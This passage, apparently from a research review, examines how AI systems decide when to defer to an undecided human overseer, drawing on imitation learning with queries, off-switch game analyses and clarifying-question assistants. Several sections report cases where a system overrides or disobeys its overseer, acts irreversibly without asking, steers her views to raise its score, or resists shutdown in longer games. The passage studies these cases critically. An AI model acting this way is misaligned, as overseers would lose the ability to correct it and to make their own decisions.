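1. It updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the mentor chose herself.
2. It ranks the models and keeps the top ones. A model stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. Designers choose α, which is a small number.
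3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it.
4. It picks an action with those probabilities. They often add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the mentor, who chooses the action.

For example, if four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% and α is 0.05, the first three stay and the fourth drops out, because it would need at least 5%.

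The query probability is 1 − Σ*_a_* min*_m_* *P_m_*(*a*), where *P_m_*(*a*) is the probability that top model *m* gives to action *a*. The table applies this formula to a request that the manager can only approve or refuse, when two equally probable models remain.

| Chance of yes, model 1 | Chance of yes, model 2 | Average | Lowest for yes | Lowest for no | Query probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
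| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An AI that looked only at the average would put the chance of yes at 50% in every row. With two possible actions, the query probability is the highest chance of yes among the top models minus the lowest, so it depends on the AI's uncertainty about the manager's answer distribution, not on how much her answers vary. The entropy formula ranks the rows in the same order, giving them 0, 0.53 and 1 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

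The rule is also very cautious, because a top model counts in full no matter how improbable it is. If the first model in the second row had a probability of 99% and the second model only 1%, the imitator would still ask 80% of the time, as long as α was small enough to keep both.

### A travel agent who varies her choices

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a mentor at an expensive travel agency who chooses a kind of restaurant for each of three clients. Each time, she makes four yes-or-no choices about whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. Many clients want variety, so she says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. She does this by intuition and couldn't write the probabilities down. Three clients and four features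 give 12 probabilities, each with three possible values, so the imitator has 3¹² = 531,441 models to consider.

The clients are fussy and leave once the recommendations they have received are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right set. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one restaurant without one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the mentor an average of about 487 times, and no client left. A client needs a restaurant in about three steps out of eight, so the imitator asked the mentor on roughly 4% of requests.

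A rough calculation gives a similar number. The imitator drops a model once it is about 10¹⁴ times less probable than the leading one, which takes 46.5 bits of evidence. When the imitator has to tell a probability of 1/3 from one of 2/3, each answer provides a third of a bit on average. The imitator therefore needs about 140 answers per client, or 420 in all, and somewhat more because it has to wait for whichever feature takes longest.

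Until then, very improbable models can still affect what the imitator does. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave one combination of features for the second client a 22% chance. The imitator used 11%, because a model about four million times less probable gave that figure.

Once the imitator knows the probabilities, it varies the restaurants itself and stops asking. An imitator that asked whenever it couldn't predict the next answer would keep asking. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) tested such a rule on an agent that follows directions through simulated houses. The agent asked at 27% of steps when its teacher always gave the same advice, and at 39% when the teacher chose at random among good moves. Under a second method, in which the agent asks only when it expects to make too little progress towards its goal, the rate rose only from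 28% to 30%. But that method requires a known distance to the goal, which doesn't exist for a request to delete a dead man's messages.

### Guarantees and assumptions

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. If we add up the cube of the query probability over all time, the expected total is finite. For example, a query probability of 1/√*t* at step *t* would meet this condition and produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

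They also prove that events that would be very unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. While the true model of the mentor is among the top models, the imitator's own chance of taking an action can't exceed hers, because it uses the lowest figure. The action can also happen when the imitator asks and she picks it. If θ is the query probability, then at each step

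chance of the action with the imitator ≤ (1 + θ) × chance of the action with the mentor.

If the manager would never sell a customer's messages, the imitator never sells them either. If she would do so one time in 1,000 and θ is 0.2, the chance that the imitator does so at that step is at most 1.2 in 1,000. The factors multiply over many steps, so the guarantee is much weaker over a long period.

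Both theorems assume that the true mentor is among the imitator's models. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly. The theorem about unlikely events also assumes that the mentor and the surroundings respond the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness.

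The bounds are also loose. If all the travel agency's models start equally probable, the first theorem limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway, so only the simulation shows that a few hundred queries are enough.

When Cohen presented the algorithm in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* in 2021, Paul Christiano objected that it might have to ask its mentor far too often. If there are *N* models and almost every decision exposes only one wrong model, the AI has to ask about *N* times to find the right one. Cohen agreed that this could happen but thought it far-fetched, because in practice a large share of the wrong models would fail early on.

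### An undecided manager in the mentor's place

The travel agent wants variety, so an imitator that varies the restaurants does what she wants. An undecided manager can give answers that vary in the same way without wanting variety.

Suppose the support system has three models of her, which give a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that she will approve a deletion. They start equally probable, and α is 0.01. After eight queries, she has approved four requests and refused four. The 50% model has a probability of about 97%, but the other two still have 1.6% each, so the query probability remains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After ten queries, with five answers each way, the outer models fall to 0.6% each and drop out, so the query probability drops from 0.8 to zero.

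From then on, the system tosses a coin for every family. It also stops learning about the manager, because only her own answers change the models' probabilities. That is right if she is running a trial and wants to grant half the requests at random. But if she is undecided, requests are granted or refused by chance, and she no longer sees the ones that might have prompted her to settle the question. A rule that uses only her answers has to treat both cases the same way.

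The outcome is no better if her answers depend on whether a message opens with grief or privacy. Once all the top models have learned this pattern, the system decides based on the opening line, again without asking her.

### Whether the manager would have done the same

A defender of the algorithm could say that it works as intended, because the manager would have approved about half the requests at random and the imitator does the same. The imitator's models can also depend on the whole history, so they can represent a manager who is undecided today and makes up her mind later.

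How well this defence works depends on what would make her settle on a view. Suppose she reads a weekly report on every request, whoever decided it, and forms a firm view after 20 requests. The imitator decides the first 20 by coin toss. After that, some of its top models predict that she will always say yes, and others that she will always say no. The lowest probability that any top model gives to each answer is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask her. The defence succeeds, provided the right model is still among the top ones.

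Now suppose that reading reports has no effect on her, and that she settles only after deciding 20 requests herself, because having to decide makes her think. The imitator may model this perfectly and still stop querying her after ten. All its top models agree that she would answer at random today, so the query probability is zero and she never reaches 20. The imitator queries her only when its models disagree about her present answer distribution, and it gives no weight to whether a query might help her settle.

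This second manager also violates the fairness condition because her answers depend on who decided the earlier requests, so the theorem about unlikely events no longer applies. If she would have settled on keeping the messages, 500 deletions among the next 1,000 families would have been impossible with her in charge, but we should expect about that many from the imitator.

A third manager might decide the first request more or less at random and then follow that precedent. An imitator that has seen her do this on other topics could toss a coin for the first family and follow the result for all the others. Each outcome would be as likely as if she had decided. But she wouldn't have made up her own mind, and making up one's own mind was Williams's reason for allowing arbitrary choices.

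### A single irreversible decision

Suppose the company is closing an old version of its service and must decide whether to keep or delete an archive of dead customers' messages. It will face this decision only once, and nobody can undo a deletion.

The imitator may well ask the manager here, because models that agree about single requests can disagree about a whole archive. But if all the top models extend her 50/50 answers to the archive, the imitator would have a 50% chance of deleting it without asking her. The theorem about unlikely events wouldn't protect the archive, because the manager herself isn't unlikely to delete it.

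The defence that she would have deleted the archive with the same probability rests on quick answers to requests with two buttons. If the decision had been hers from the start, she might have put it off, talked to a lawyer and some of the families, and come to a view. If she would have kept the archive 90% of the time after a week of this, the imitator is five times as likely to delete it as she would have been.

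Designers could add "wait" to the list of actions. If the manager usually waits before big decisions, the imitator would learn to wait too. They could also add the "I can't decide" button. If she pressed it for 70% of requests, the imitator would return "I can't decide" 70% of the time, and the company could hold those cases for her. But both remedies depend on how she has behaved before, and she may never have faced a decision like this one.

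Even if she would have tossed a coin, asking would take her a few minutes and might make her think. The query rule doesn't depend on the stakes, so if the models agree, the query probability is zero for the archive, as it is for a restaurant.

### Other ways to decide when to ask

An earlier agent, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), pursues reward instead of copying its mentor. It keeps the most probable models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It defers to the mentor when that worst case is zero, or when a randomly drawn model of the mentor, in a randomly drawn model of the world, would earn more than the worst case by a random margin. In the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor, and the rate at which it defers falls toward zero. If it is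 pessimistic enough, it probably never causes a kind of event that has never happened before, so it would probably leave the first deletion of an archive to the manager. But it doesn't preserve the variety in a mentor's choices, and if the mentor were undecided, it would choose based on reward. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of ½, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

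Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, propose using the imitator from 2022 to restrain an AI that seeks reward. A budget, measured in KL divergence, limits how far the AI may depart in total from the imitator's probabilities. While the true mentor is among the top models, this rules out anything she would never do. But it gives little protection on questions where she is undecided. Changing a 50% chance of deletion to 100% uses only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of the budget. With a budget of 10, the smaller of the two in the paper's language model experiments, the AI could settle 14 such questions in whichever way earned more reward. The researchers add that it is an open question how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computing.

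A rule in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) has the opposite effect on an undecided manager. It is meant for experts whose answers are noisy, and it has the AI ask when the gap between the two most likely answers is small compared with the AI's uncertainty about their probabilities. If the AI puts the chance of yes at 52%, give or take three points, it asks, but at 80% with the same uncertainty it acts. A manager who is exactly 50/50 would therefore keep getting queries, which gives her more chances to form a view. But the AI would also pester a manager who wants variety, and for one who says yes 60% of the time it would eventually approve every request, because the rule aims for the most likely answer and treats the rest as error.

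Research on robots has tended to assume that the person being asked has an answer. *REALM* (2025), a method for deciding what kind of help a robot should request, explicitly assumes that "the human knows what needs to be done". Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, want a robot to ask for help when its training demonstrations don't cover a situation, and not merely because people performed the task in several valid ways. Their measure compares the new situation with the demonstrated ones but doesn't check whether people acted consistently in them. With such a measure, a thousand contradictory decisions about deletion could make the next request look as familiar as a thousand consistent ones would.

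Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study mistakes that nobody can undo. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, and they prove that it performs nearly as well as its mentor while its queries become rarer. If it had seen nothing like the archive, it would probably ask. But in their model each step has a "correct" action, which the mentor reveals when asked, and they compare the agent with policies that always do the same thing in the same situation. The agent would therefore treat an undecided manager's answer about the archive as correct and rely on it in similar cases later.

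## The off-switch game with an undecided human

The imitator decides whether to ask its mentor without considering what is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that does consider the stakes. The paper examines when a robot would let a human switch it off, but the same calculation applies to any decision that an AI could pass to its overseer.

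The robot has an action in mind, such as deleting a dead customer's messages. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act without asking, which gives the human a utility of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. At the messaging company, this means that the messages stay.
- It can propose the action and let her decide. She either allows it, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

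The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know *U*. She knows it but can't simply write it down for the robot. If π(*U*) is the probability that she allows an action worth *U*, the advantage of deferring to her is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

The first term is the expected value when she decides. The second is the better of acting and switching off.

Suppose the support system assigns probability 0.6 to a deletion being worth +1 and 0.4 to it being worth −1. Acting is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the manager always judges correctly, she allows only the good deletions, so deferring is worth 0.6, which is 0.4 more than acting. If she answers at random, she allows half of the good deletions and half of the bad ones, so deferring is worth ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, which is 0.1 less than acting. If she is right with probability *r*, deferring is worth *r* − 0.4. It beats acting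 only if she is right more than 60% of the time, which is how often the system's own best guess is right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who judges correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain grows with the robot's ignorance. If deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.51 and −10 with probability 0.49, acting is still worth 0.2 on average, but the advantage of deferring to a perfect judge rises from 0.4 to 4.9. The advantage of deferring to a manager who answers at random stays at −0.1.

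For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they split the advantage into two parts:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

π′ measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing an action rises with the action's value. If she answers at random, π′ is zero and the formula no longer depends on the variance. So even a robot that knows almost nothing about what she wants would do better not to ask her.

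### Treating indecision as noise

Now suppose the manager is undecided. Her answers depend on the opening line of each request, so when the system varies the openings, she says yes half the time. The system concludes that she answers at random. It still estimates that deletion is probably good, because it knows that managers at similar companies approved 60% of such requests. By the formula, it should then delete the messages without asking her.

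But the 0.6 was supposed to be the probability that deletion is good by her standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a key assumption that the human acts at least roughly according to a utility function. If she has no settled view, there may be no fact for the system's estimate to match, and the system overrides her because of a number that describes other managers. It would also be most willing to override her on the questions where she is most undecided, because her answers look most random there.

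Deleting the messages goes against her view no more than keeping them does, but the system still gains nothing by bypassing her, because the extra 0.1 is an improvement by a standard she doesn't hold. Bypassing her also does harm that the calculation leaves out, since nobody can restore the messages and she loses a chance to make up her mind.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, list inconsistent preferences as a cause of irrational decisions. They show that a robot needs only five numbers to decide whether to defer: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. The human's accuracy on good actions and her accuracy on bad ones matter separately. If the manager approves everything, deferring is worth 0.2, the same as acting. If she stops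 every bad deletion but also refuses three in ten good ones, deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

To make the human fit game theory, Wängberg and colleagues model her as someone who maximises her utility *u* with probability *p* and otherwise maximises −*u*. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who tries to minimise her own utility is counterintuitive. Two opposed utility functions are not a bad description of an undecided manager, but the model counts one as hers and the other as error. When *p* is ½, swapping the two functions wouldn't change how likely each of her answers is, so her answers can't show which function is hers.

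### A rational human who looks irrational

The same three researchers derive the danger formally in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Their human has two utility functions, which could stand for the family's comfort and the customer's privacy. When she has to choose between options that she can't compare, she weights the two functions and adds them up, but the weights vary a little each time. If option *x* is ahead of *y* by *d*₁ on the first function and *d*₂ on the second, and the first has an average weight of *t*, she picks *x* with a probability of about

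Φ((*t d*₁ + (1 − *t*) *d*₂) / (τ |*d*₁ − *d*₂|)),

where τ measures how much her weights vary and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, let *t* be 0.52 and τ be 0.05. If deletion is ahead by 10 on comfort and behind by 10 on privacy, it is ahead by 0.4 on average, and she approves it 66% of the time. If it is ahead by 0.4 on both, the average is the same, but she always approves it. So her answers vary in the first case because her values conflict. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the variation as mistakes. If it is also certain that deletion is worth 0.4, it never defers, because acting is worth 0.4 and deferring is worth only 0.66 × 0.4 ≈ 0.26.

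A robot that tracks its own uncertainty may still defer. In a simulation of 1,000 people, each person gave the robot 30 noisy choices to learn from. A robot that made a single best estimate of each person's utility never deferred, while robots that also estimated their uncertainty sometimes did. But uncertainty is a weak safeguard for an undecided overseer, because it makes deferring worthwhile only to the extent that her answers track a value.

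Their remedy is to let the human say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot keep her utility functions separate. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no other choice is better for her on both functions. But this doesn't rule out deleting the messages, which isn't dominated either if it comforts the family at the expense of privacy. The messages are safe only because their robot takes no action by default in such cases.

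The paper also covers someone who has a single utility function but can't tell two options apart when their values are close. She would also say that she can't choose, but the paper shows that the robot should not defer to her if it knows both values. An AI that is told "I can't decide" therefore has to know whether the person has no settled preference or just can't tell which option she values more.

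### When the value is real

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which overriding a human is clearly right. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's interest in arriving safely doesn't depend on whether the toddler would press the switch.

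Adults can be in a similar position. Suppose the manager has to judge whether a death certificate is forged, and the forgeries are so good that she might as well guess. The certificate is still either genuine or not, and the registry office could say which, so the system's checks can be right or wrong about it. If they are right 60% of the time, the system has good reason to rely on them over her guess.

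To tell which reading fits, designers can ask whether anything besides the overseer's own verdict could show that an answer was wrong. The registry's records could show that an answer about the certificate was wrong, but nothing similar exists for the choice between the family's comfort and the customer's privacy, unless the manager would reach the same conclusion however she thought it through. Many requests raise both kinds of question, and the system can rely on its own estimate for the certificate while leaving the other choice to her.

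Someone who believes there is a right answer about the messages, whatever the manager thinks, could say that the 0.6 refers to that answer. But the robot would then be maximising something other than its overseer's utility, and its designers would need a separate argument for letting its moral estimate override hers.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version of the game in which the human gives orders and the robot may disobey. The robot infers her priorities from her orders and does what it thinks is best for her. If its model of her is right, it eventually outperforms a robot that always obeys, and its advantage is larger the less rational she is. An undecided overseer would look very irrational to such a robot, so it would expect to gain a lot by disobeying her.

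Milli and colleagues also found that when the robot's model leaves out features the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient, so they recommend including too many features rather than too few. To detect missing features, they propose that the robot obey every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulations) and estimate the human's priorities from each order alone. If those estimates often favour a different action from the one she ordered, the model is probably missing features, and the robot should go on obeying.

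An undecided manager would pass this test, because priorities that put the family first explain each of her yeses and priorities that put privacy first explain each of her noes. The robot would have to check whether one set of priorities explains several of her orders together. Even then, she could fail that check because she answered carelessly.

### Waiting while the human thinks

The original game has no option to postpone the decision. Suppose the support system can keep the messages for now, give the manager time to think, and then ask her, and that doing this reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05. The table shows the value of each choice if there is a correct answer for her to find.

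| Choice | She judges correctly now | Random now, correct after thinking | Random even after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask now | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wait, then ask | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

If she answers at random now, the system does better in the original game by acting without her. Waiting is much better if thinking will help her, and the system doesn't need to be sure that it will. If the probability that it will help is *q*, waiting is worth 0.05 + 0.5*q*, which is more than acting is worth whenever *q* is above 0.3.

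Some undecided people need to try the options more than they need to think about them. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) modelled a person who learns what she likes by trying options and seeing how rewarding each one is. The robot sees only which options she picks. The researchers warn that methods that treat her choices as roughly optimal can fail, because she is still finding out what she wants. They also found that people who choose better on their own don't always do better with the robot's help, because the result also depends on how much the robot can learn from their choices.

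Reflection might instead create the manager's view. Suppose she has a 60% chance of ending up in favour of deletion and a 40% chance of ending up against it, depending on what she happens to read first. If we score each outcome by the view she ends up with, waiting is again worth 0.55, because the system will do whatever she settles on. But this scoring gives the system a reason to influence her. If it can choose her reading so that she is certain to favour deletion, its score rises to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Designers would have to stop the system from counting approval it produced itself, for instance by letting someone else choose what she reads.

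Recent theory mostly avoids this problem by assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) assumes the human knows her objective from the start. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets her preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot affect them. It also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn without this restriction.

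Delay can also lower the payoff by more than 0.05. If each day lowers it by 0.05 and the manager needs *n* days to reach the correct answer, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.05*n*. If *n* is eight or more, waiting is no better than acting immediately. If a fraudster is using the dead man's account to write to his friends, even one day may be too long. The system could then lock the account, which stops the fraud without deciding what happens to the messages.

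Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examine the game's assumptions that it lasts one round and that asking carries no penalty. In a longer game, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would lose its chance to learn and act later. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's utility won't defer even to a perfectly rational human. They advise people who want to stay in charge not to penalise questions.

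Waiting also has to end. *Vision* (2026), a paper about assistants that act on their own initiative, suggests that users could postpone questions and that an assistant should recognise when observation has not resolved an ambiguity. If the manager is still undecided after weeks of thought, more waiting is unlikely to help, and the company needs a default, such as keeping the messages.

### Deference that doesn't depend on good answers

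Even a human with a settled view may not get to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In its example, an AI has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows which operating system she has, and only the AI knows which system the code was written for. The four combinations of her system and the code's intended system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

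| Human's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So under the best plan, the AI sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and get (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Sharing information in this way would also help a manager who is missing a fact, but not one who is undecided. Garber and colleagues add that giving the human more information, but not everything the AI knows, can make the AI defer less.

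Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. The AI might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. The second reason is especially strong when the overseer is undecided, because there may be no preference to learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also notes that the case for deference weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident.

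Designers could instead make deference a goal of its own. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate goals, including deference, keeping the off switch available, and doing its task. It weights them so that the task can't outweigh the safety goals. Benavoli and colleagues similarly propose giving shutdown instructions priority over any task. An agent built this way has no reason to override the manager just because her answers look random.

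The system would still immediately act on whichever answer the opening line produced. To protect an undecided overseer, it also needs to be able to hold an irreversible action after she approves it and ask her again with a different opening line.

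## Assistants for users who have not decided what they want

An assistant that waits gives an undecided user time to think, but she still has to think alone. It could also help her reach a view, for example by showing her what each option would look like in practice.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for an AI that serves undecided people, mostly recommends restraint. It describes a very powerful AI that does what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. Such an AI has to predict wishes that people don't have yet, and Yudkowsky names two ways those wishes can fail to give it a clear answer.

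### Spread and muddle

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. There is spread if you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, but none if it is predictable whether you will want one.

A user is muddled when their wants contradict each other. Suppose they wouldn't want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain that they wanted one if they didn't get it.

Yudkowsky allows the 30% to come from quantum randomness, facts the AI doesn't know, or calculations too long to finish. Spread therefore mixes the AI's ignorance with real openness about what the person will want. Muddle avoids this problem because an AI can be certain in advance that a person would regret either choice. If the manager at the messaging company would regret both deleting a dead customer's messages and keeping them, a better predictor won't help. But she can be undecided without muddle if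 she would be content with either outcome.

Under the proposal, when humanity's future course shows a lot of spread, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If spread and muddle together become too great, a newly built AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

Yudkowsky also wants uncertain wishes to count for more as reasons for the AI to hold back than as reasons for it to act. Suppose the AI predicts an 80% chance that our future selves, after growing and learning for a very long time, would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand today. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. By the same reasoning, the AI should hold off deleting the messages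 if there is a fair chance that the manager will come to want them kept, but the same chance that she will want them deleted doesn't justify deleting them today.

Because spread includes ignorance, an AI following these rules would sometimes wait for a decision when it could have learned the answer by asking one question. The rules are also better suited to a system that controls humanity's future than to a writing assistant, which can't reasonably shut down whenever a user is unsure about the tone of an essay.

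### Clarifying questions need an answer to find

Developers usually train assistants to respond to vague requests with clarifying questions, which works well when the user knows the answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. A simulated user had the full description and answered only what the assistant asked. The researchers rewarded the assistant, the small language model Qwen3-8B, for the share of missing details that appeared in its final description.

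When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the trained and untrained versions recovered about 14% and 15%, so nearly all the improvement came from better questions. With the trained assistant, 76 real people trying to reproduce a picture in front of them got closer matches while answering fewer questions.

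*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who, unlike all of those above, does not yet fully know what they want. The user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" When the assistant asks what type of unique tone, the user doesn't know. A very emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. The user realises only after several more attempts that the essay should be revealing but emotionally restrained.

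The question about tone failed because the user had no settled preference to report. The drafts helped because people can often react to an example even when they can't describe what they want. Even a wrong draft is useful, since it rules out an option.

### How DiscoverLLM simulates an undecided user

Kim and colleagues built a simulated user who behaves this way and used it to train assistants. They represent what the user wants as a tree. A general requirement, such as "includes an animal", leads to a more specific one, "includes a pet", which leads to "a cat" and "indoors". The user starts with a few general requirements and can discover a specific one only after the one above it.

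Each requirement is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The user can state a discovered requirement outright and can hint at an emerging one ("maybe a smaller animal?"). About an undiscovered one, the user can say only that something doesn't feel right. Suppose the user has discovered "pet" but not "cat". The assistant's next reply can then have three effects:

- If it contains a story about a cat, or asks whether the user would like a cat, "cat" becomes discovered.
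- If it only asks "what type of pet?", nothing changes and the user answers vaguely.
- If it offers near misses, such as a dog or a rabbit, each one adds 0.25 to a score. "Cat" moves up one stage if the score exceeds a threshold, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1. Three near misses in the first such reply therefore have a 75% chance of moving it up. If they fail, the threshold drops by 0.75, so later attempts are more likely to succeed.

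The trees come from finished works: stories posted on Reddit, news articles and vector drawings. A language model lists the requirements each work meets, makes them more and more general, and arranges them in trees. Each work yields about 27 requirements on average. Another language model plays the user.

The assistant's reward for each reply is the number of newly discovered requirements, minus a length penalty of at most 1. For example, a reply that reveals two requirements but runs 500 tokens (pieces of words) over the limit earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

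To produce training data, the researchers had two OpenAI models reply at each turn, GPT-4.1 with instructions to explore options and GPT-4o mini without instructions. The conversation continued from the reply with the higher reward. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to imitate the better replies and to prefer them to the worse ones. They also trained Qwen through direct interaction with the simulated user.

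### What the training achieved

The table shows the percentage of requirements discovered after five turns, excluding those that all or none of the models found. CollabLLM is an earlier version of Llama that other researchers trained to ask follow-up and clarifying questions.

| Assistant | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, told to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
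| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, DiscoverLLM training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, told to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, DiscoverLLM training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Telling Llama to help users work out what they wanted made it worse on all three tasks, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The same instruction helped Qwen with stories because Qwen offered concrete options instead. CollabLLM, which was trained to ask clarifying questions, also did worse on every task than Llama without that training.

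These comparisons partly reflect the simulator's rules. Kim and colleagues assumed that an undecided user learns nothing from an open question, so an assistant that asks open questions was bound to score badly. But a real person may work out an answer because someone asked.

Finding more requirements also didn't always produce a better result. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked for a finished piece and had another model check it against the most specific requirements. The trained Llama in the table found more requirements in stories than the untrained one but satisfied slightly fewer (28.4% compared with 30.0%). The trained Qwen satisfied more than the untrained one (33.7% compared with 30.4%).

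Kim and colleagues then had 75 real people write a story, poem or essay with one of the three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained version and 72% for the version with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the trained version's lead over the untrained one amounts to one person. The participants' comments are more informative than the ratings. Some felt that the trained assistant anticipated their thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

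The trained Llama also did best on CollabLLM's own test, in which the simulated user has a complete article in mind. An assistant that shows examples may therefore not need to know first whether its user is undecided or just hasn't said what they want. But this depends on wrong examples doing little harm. A bad draft wastes only a minute of reading, but a deletion carried out as an example for the manager could not be undone. The support system could instead show her the letter that a family would receive under each policy, and what would remain in the account.

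### A hidden preference or none

The simulated user has a settled view, even though they can't name it, because they would recognise "a cat" as right whenever it came up. They are like the woman who prefers law to poetry without knowing it, rather than the woman with a preference gap.

Chan and colleagues made a similar choice in the assistive multi-armed bandit, their earlier model of a person who learns what she likes by trying options. A robot can infer how each meal went if a diner returns to a restaurant after every good meal and switches after every bad one. But the diner, too, is learning about rewards that existed before she tried anything.

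Kim and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They write that, in practice, users may start with no direction and construct what they want entirely through the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. In their model, the assistant can only bring out possibilities that the user is already disposed towards. They also assume that users never abandon a requirement once they have discovered it, and they found a real reversal in only 4 of the 75 human conversations. This is mild support for the assumption, since the task took about 15 minutes on average and nobody had to make the same choices again a week later.

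To test whether an assistant finds preferences or creates them, researchers could give 200 people the same writing task and randomly show half a sad draft first and the other half a funny one. Both groups would then see the same further options and could ask for any changes. If 60% of each group ended up with a sad story, the first draft made no difference on average, as we would expect if people had hidden preferences. If 75% of the first group and 40% of the second did, the first draft determined the tone for at least 35% of people. The support system could also randomly vary the order in which managers see draft policies, although it would need many managers or many similar policies to measure the effect.

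### Questions that find nothing

Even when a user's intent is complete, a sensible question often asks about something the intent doesn't cover. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed important details, such as the time or place, from 518 queries based on real searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu. Seven language models each asked one clarifying question per query. Another language model played the user. It could see the full query but had to answer "unknown" if the query didn't contain the answer.

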